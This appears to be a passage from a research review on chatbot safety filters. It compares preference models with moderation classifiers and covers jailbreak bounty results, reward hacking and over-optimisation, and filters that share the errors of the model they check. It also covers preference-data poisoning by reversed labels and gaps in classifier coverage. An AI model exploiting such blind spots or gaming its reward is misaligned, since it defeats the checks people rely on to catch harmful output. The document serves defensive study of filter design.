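| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the last design, a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activations sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the scores from both. On stored attacks, the larger classifier's scores matched the probe's less closely than they matched the small classifier's, which helps explain why combining the probe with the larger classifier worked well.

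The newer designs together had eight serious attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. If the true rates were equal and the queries independent, a gap this large in their favour would occur only about 4% of the time. The evidence doesn't show which newer design is the most robust. The rate for the design with two ordinary classifiers would produce about 1.7 serious attacks in 198,000 queries, so finding one is unsurprising. The questions, the payments and the chatbots under attack also varied between tests.

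Four attacks got the older design to answer all eight questions. Nobody found such an attack on the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one serious attack on it took 30 hours to find. Participants in the bounty programme also found no such attack on the design with two ordinary classifiers, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The lack of a successful attack in a bounty programme therefore doesn't rule one out.

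Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that improvement can't come from the new design, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer comparison. The new design's reduction in computation is much clearer.

An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that worked on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

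### The training objective or the training data?

Anthropic's results don't show that classifiers are inherently more robust than preference models. Its classifiers enforced a narrow policy, were trained on disguised attacks, and had thresholds tuned on ordinary conversations. Most preference models have none of these advantages, and none of these studies had people attack a preference model in the same way.

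Models can be sensitive to wording without pairwise training. Wu and colleagues trained their own reward model on numerical ratings, and the guard models learned from safety labels, yet both were sensitive to wording. WildGuard and the work by Bukharin and colleagues also show that adversarial data helped both with and without pairwise training. The training data therefore probably explain a large part of the difference in robustness.

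More adversarial pairs may not fix one weakness of pairwise training. If a jailbreak phrase raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, the pairwise loss doesn't penalise the increase, however many pairs contain the phrase. Training on a response labelled "unsafe" would penalise it directly. Adversarial data may therefore help a classifier more than a preference model when the filter has to block single responses, but not when it only ranks drafts.

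Researchers could separate the effects of the training data and the objective by training four models from the same pretrained network, on the same ordinary prompts and responses. Two would learn from comparisons and two from safety labels, and one of each pair would also train on the same adversarial examples. The researchers would set each model's threshold to block the same share of safe responses in ordinary traffic, then have people attack each model separately, with equal time and pay. If the two models with adversarial training did equally well, the data would explain most of the difference. If the one trained on labels did better, the objective would matter too. Researchers could also measure the comparison-trained models' scores relative to the score of a refusal, which would show how much of the remaining difference came from prompt offsets.

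None of these studies compares how each kind of filter holds up under attack. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) runs reWordBench on two kinds of preference model, but both learn from comparisons. Jiang and colleagues trained CSRM on safety labels with and without added comparisons, but they measured ranking, classification and calibration, not resistance to new attacks.

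## When the filter shares the errors of the model it checks

A filter can also miss unsafe responses when nobody is attacking it. This is a particular risk for a preference model, because the developer has usually trained the language model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

The argument is that a filter makes a system safer only when it blocks something the language model got wrong. Training against a preference model penalises low-scoring responses, so it mostly removes the unsafe responses with low scores. Most of the unsafe responses that remain score high, and the preference model will pass them if the developer also uses it as a filter.

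### What training leaves behind

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 drafts and 100 are unsafe. At the chosen threshold, the preference model blocks 90 of these and misses 10. The developer then trains the language model against the preference model. In a new set of 1,000 drafts, only 10 are unsafe, but the preference model misses 6 of them. It now misses 60% of unsafe drafts instead of 10%, even though it hasn't changed.

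| | Unsafe drafts | Share the filter misses | Unsafe responses shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training, preference model as filter | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| After training, same preference model as filter | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| After training, filter with unrelated errors | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Training still helped, since the system now shows fewer unsafe responses. But the preference model only cuts the share of unsafe responses from 1% to 0.6%, while a filter whose errors were unrelated to the language model's would cut it to 0.1%.

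A filter helps only where the language model fails, and how it fails depends on the prompts. A jailbreak can make the language model produce outputs that training had almost eliminated, and the preference model may well give these low scores. A preference model could therefore be more useful as a filter under attack than in ordinary use, unless the attack also misleads the preference model.

A stronger objection is that training does not remove every draft the preference model would score low. Developers stop training early and often penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, and the model still picks its words partly at random. The preference model's score can therefore still help the filter catch bad drafts. If training had left 40 low-scoring drafts instead of 4, the filter would miss 6 of 46 bad drafts, or 13%.

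However, the system would still show 6 unsafe responses in 1,000, because the filter blocks the low-scoring drafts either way. With a fixed threshold, safety depends on whether training reduces or increases the number of unsafe drafts that score *high*.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

Training a language model against a reward model can make its responses worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges, to avoid the cost of human labels. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the score from the larger reward model rose at first and then fell.

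They described the gain in the larger model's score with two formulas:

best-of-N selection: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-N selection, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at d = α / β. The KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000, so selecting from 16 drafts is fairly mild optimisation. Reinforcement learning usually moves the language model much further.

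Gao and colleagues also found that penalising the KL divergence from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty didn't produce better responses at any given distance from the original model, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Regularising training in this way therefore limits the damage only if the developer makes the penalty strong enough.

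The fall suggests that the proxies made systematic errors as well as random ones. Training can exploit systematic errors, and a filter would repeat them. Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would always mean a better response on average, though the gain in quality would be smaller than the gain in score. With equal variation in quality and noise, the expected quality of a response scoring 2 points above average would be 1 point above average.

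Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 drafts. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

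√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If data is the limit and the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%.

All these experiments measured average quality. An average can improve while rare, dangerous responses become more common, so these results don't show how many unsafe responses a filter would miss after training.

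### Limiting the damage at run time

Best-of-N selection has the same weakness, even though it involves no further training. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this weakness to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. As the number of drafts, N, grows, the top score is more likely to be partly a mistake. They prove that, under common conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. A developer can therefore search for a single best N.

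One remedy is soft best-of-N selection, which makes higher-scoring drafts more likely to win but doesn't always choose the top one:

P(choose draft) ∝ e^(λ × score)

When λ = 1, drafts with scores of 3, 2 and 0 have a 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5% chance of being chosen. A larger λ makes the top draft more likely to be chosen, and λ = 0 makes all drafts equally likely. Another remedy, Best-of-Poisson, varies the number of drafts randomly around a chosen average. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best setting for any of these methods, but it needs a sample of responses with true quality scores, for example from a more expensive judge.

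In one test, Khalaf and colleagues corrupted a reward model's ranking of only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about 50 drafts upwards, well-tuned soft selection gave roughly 10% higher true quality than always taking the top draft. When the reward model is consistently wrong, the best setting is λ = 0, which means choosing a draft at random. Wachi and colleagues' experiment with the Beaver reward model was such a case, since random choice was safer.

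Soft selection sometimes shows the user a draft that the preference model correctly scored low, so the developer should remove clearly unsafe drafts before selection.

### A classifier can become entangled too

A moderation classifier avoids these problems only as long as its score isn't used in training. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using such a score in training. They trained two language models with rewards from Jev, the yes-or-no judge that Cognetti and Krishnamachari had used mainly to filter prompts. The basic reward for a response to a harmful prompt was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful.

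Lee and colleagues counted "confident misses", the harmful responses that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. They measured both the *share* of harmful responses that were confident misses and the *amount* of confident misses as a fraction of all responses to harmful prompts. In the invented example above, the share rises from 10% to 60% while the amount falls from 1% to 0.6%. They call this "concentration". If the amount rises too, they call it "escape", because the language model is producing more harmful output that Jev fails to detect.

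With the basic reward, the amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11 training runs, significantly in seven, but its share rose in most. In two other runs, the researchers gave a reward of 1 whenever Jev's probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the amount rose significantly in both. This may be because an all-or-nothing reward does not increase when the language model improves a response that already passes. When WildGuard supplied the reward, one of the two reference judges detected a significant rise in one of two runs.

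These results support the argument about shared errors, but also show that training against a judge can make the whole system safer. Training with an added reward for helpfulness cut the success rate of attacks on one language model from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, as measured by a separate classifier.

The exact amounts are uncertain because other language models judged which responses were harmful. When people checked responses that Jev had confidently passed but a reference judge had flagged, they found only 13.3% harmful, which left ten confirmed misses. Other language-model judges, including leading ones, caught at most one of the ten, so sending such cases to a stronger model might not help much.

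### Training away from the threshold

*Don't Walk the Line* proposes a different way to use a classifier in training. It argues that training a language model to avoid being blocked can push its responses to just below the threshold. An unsafe draft with a score of 0.7 need only change enough to reach 0.45, where a small error by the classifier decides whether users see it. The paper's method, Boundary Guidance, instead rewards responses for being far from the threshold on either side:

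reward = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a reward model's helpfulness score and t is the classifier's probability that the response is unsafe. A response with t = 0.45 gets 0.05 from the second term, while one with t = 0.05 or t = 0.95 gets 0.45. The reasoning is that as t rises, showing a response gets worse and blocking it gets better. At a well-chosen threshold the two are equally good, so the system does worst there.

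The researchers trained four language models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, using Llama Guard 2 both in training and as the run-time filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what the whole system showed, on a scale from 0 (negligible harm) to 3. The table gives the average harmfulness after different kinds of training:

| Language model | No extra training | Reward model only | Boundary term only | Both |
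|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Full Boundary Guidance, in the last column, made all four systems less harmful than they were without extra training. Average helpfulness changed by −0.05 to +0.13 on a scale from 1 to 4. But for the two larger Qwen models, training on the reward model alone did about as well. The boundary term helped Gemma most clearly. When trained with the boundary term alone, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, which explains its low harmfulness.

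The evidence has other gaps. Each result comes from a single training run. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated all four systems trained with only the boundary term as less harmful, but it rated three of them as less helpful. The experiments don't include a language model trained simply to avoid being blocked, which is the practice the paper criticises.

Boundary Guidance also relies on the classifier being right when it is confident. A harmful response with t = 0.02 earns a reward of 0.48, almost the maximum, so training could, as the paper acknowledges, encourage the confident misses that Lee and colleagues found. A related danger appeared in one variant, where the researchers rewarded *higher* unsafe scores on responses to unsafe prompts, expecting the filter to catch them. The filter blocked many more responses, but enough harmful ones got through to make three of the four systems more harmful.

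### Harms that a classifier doesn't cover

Classifiers also make errors unrelated to how the language model was trained. The most obvious involve harms that the classifier's policy doesn't cover. *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) tested five filters on 3,000 responses to blatantly harmful requests. Trained annotators had labelled 608 of these responses unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service, which at the time had no category for scams or illegal items, caught 4% of the unsafe responses about scams and none of those about illegal items.

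Having a category for a type of harm didn't guarantee that a filter would catch it, however. OpenAI's service had one for violence but caught none of the unsafe responses about physical harm. Llama Guard caught only 1% of those about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, perhaps partly because it had few training examples about suicide and self-harm. The best filter, GPT-4 with a prompt that listed no types of harm, caught 95% of unsafe responses and passed 88% of safe ones.

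Those filters are old, but current ones still miss new types of harm. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested current classifiers on ten sets of material from held-out harm categories. They missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of the unsafe material, while over-blocking stayed at 7% or less. The paper adds a component that estimates whether each verdict is correct under the deployer's policy. On data similar to WildGuard's training set, this component recovered 29% of the unsafe items that WildGuard had missed.

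A preference model has no list of categories, so it could catch a harm nobody thought to list, but only if people rejected similar responses in its training data. Vidgen and colleagues didn't test a preference model, and GPT-4's success with an open-ended prompt is only weak evidence that a preference model would do well.

### Flaws hidden in comparisons

A flaw in preference data is much harder to see than a category missing from a policy, which a developer can find by reading the policy. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how few bad comparisons it takes to cause such a flaw. Shi, Xie and colleagues trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then interpreted the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, some of which people can recognise. One feature, for instance, was active on harmful,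 explicit or discriminatory content.

The researchers identified 32 features related to safety and used them to find the comparisons that taught the most about it. They reversed the labels on some of these and retrained the reward model. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench when it had one billion parameters:

| Labels reversed | Chosen at random: safety | Chosen by features: safety | Chosen by features: chat |
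|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen labels lowered safety accuracy by nine points but left performance on ordinary chat almost unchanged, so a developer who tested only general chat would miss the damage. Reversing the same number of labels at random did no measurable harm. Occasional mistakes by annotators are therefore less worrying than a consistent error about one kind of response, such as the preference for confused replies in Anthropic's harmlessness data.

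Removing suspect comparisons helped a little. When the researchers used their features to find and drop the worst 4%, safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for this model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a three-billion-parameter model. Dropping 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. These tests measured ranking, not recall at a fixed threshold.

### Auditing a filter and changing its policy

To forbid something new, a developer may only need to add a sentence to the policy if the filter is a guard model that reads its policy at run time. If the filter is a preference model, the developer needs to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

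After retraining the preference model, the developer must choose a new threshold, because the prompt offsets may have changed. If the developer also trains the language model against the new version, the filter may start to share the language model's errors again.

A classifier is also easier to audit, because the developer can measure its recall separately for each rule. The features that Shi and colleagues extracted partly explain a preference model's score, but the researchers relied on GPT-4o to classify which ones concerned safety, and the method needs access to the preference model's internal activations.

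Either kind of filter needs to be tested again when any part of the system changes. Lee and colleagues suggest rescoring a fixed set of labelled responses after every update to the judge and keeping the old threshold as long as it still meets the original accuracy target. They rescored 4,324 items with a new version of Jev for $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of items in every dataset, and the new one had nearly the same number of confident misses. Choosing a new threshold would have loosened the filter by lowering the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of only one or two items. If the judge also supplies rewards, they recommend repeating the training test too.

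Updates to the language model matter most for filters that read its internal representations, such as Anthropic's activation probe. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that even small updates can silently break classifiers that work on a model's embeddings. It recommends retraining these classifiers after every update and not relying on their confidence scores to reveal a failure. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes monitoring a classifier's outputs continuously and raising an alarm when they no longer resemble its outputs on the original test data. The alarm can show that traffic has changed, but people still have to label some of that traffic to find out whether the filter is making more mistakes.

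### What a second filter can add

The two kinds of filter tend to fail for different reasons:

| Filter | Failure | Cause | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Passes the language model's remaining errors | Its score trained the language model | Recall is lower on the trained model's drafts than on other models' drafts | Filter with a model that played no part in training |
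| Preference model | Picks worse drafts as their number grows | Over-optimisation | More unsafe picks with more drafts | Draw fewer drafts, or use soft selection after filtering |
| Preference model | Prefers unsafe answers on some topics | Consistently wrong comparisons | Safety accuracy falls while chat accuracy holds | Find and remove the comparisons, then retrain |
| Classifier | Misses a whole type of harm | No rule for it, or too few examples | Very low recall in one category | Extend the policy and add labelled examples |
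| Classifier | Confidently passes more harm after training | Its score became a reward | The amount of passed harm rises | Change the reward, and filter with another model |
| Classifier | Gets worse after an update | Its inputs have changed | Scores shift on a fixed test set | Retrain and test again |

A developer can run both and block a response if either one flags it. The system then shows an unsafe response only when both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often two models make the same mistake. For filters that miss shares m₁ and m₂ of unsafe responses, it is

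both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 10%, together they miss 1% when their errors are unrelated and 10% when their errors are identical.

Real filters fall between these extremes. In Lee and colleagues' test, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, and Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of the same 30. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared about three misses. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.45. Two filters with that correlation that each missed 10% of harmful responses would both miss about 5%.

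Choosing models from different developers may help only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on true and false statements, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' judgements, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

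If two filters each miss 10% of unsafe responses, then by the formula, cutting the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the less similar filter misses 14% instead of 10%, the shared misses rise back to 4.1%. A developer should therefore measure how many unsafe responses a pair of filters misses together, instead of assuming that two different models will complement each other.

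For the trained language model in the first example, adding a classifier would help a lot, but keeping the preference model as well might not. Suppose the classifier misses half of what the preference model misses and 6% of what the preference model catches, roughly as Llama Guard 3 did relative to Jev. The unsafe responses let through would then be 0.6% of all drafts with the preference model alone, 0.32% with the classifier alone, and 0.30% with both. Running both would also add the preference model's false refusals to the classifier's.

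The preference model would be more useful if the classifier had a gap in its policy. Suppose a fifth of unsafe drafts are scams, and the classifier misses all of them and 10% of the other unsafe drafts, or 28% overall. If the preference model catches half of the scams and 40% of the classifier's other misses, the two filters together miss about 15%. Adding scams to the policy would do better, cutting the classifier's misses to 10% if it handled scams as well as other harms. But the developer would have to know about the gap to fix it, and a second filter can offer some protection before anyone finds it.
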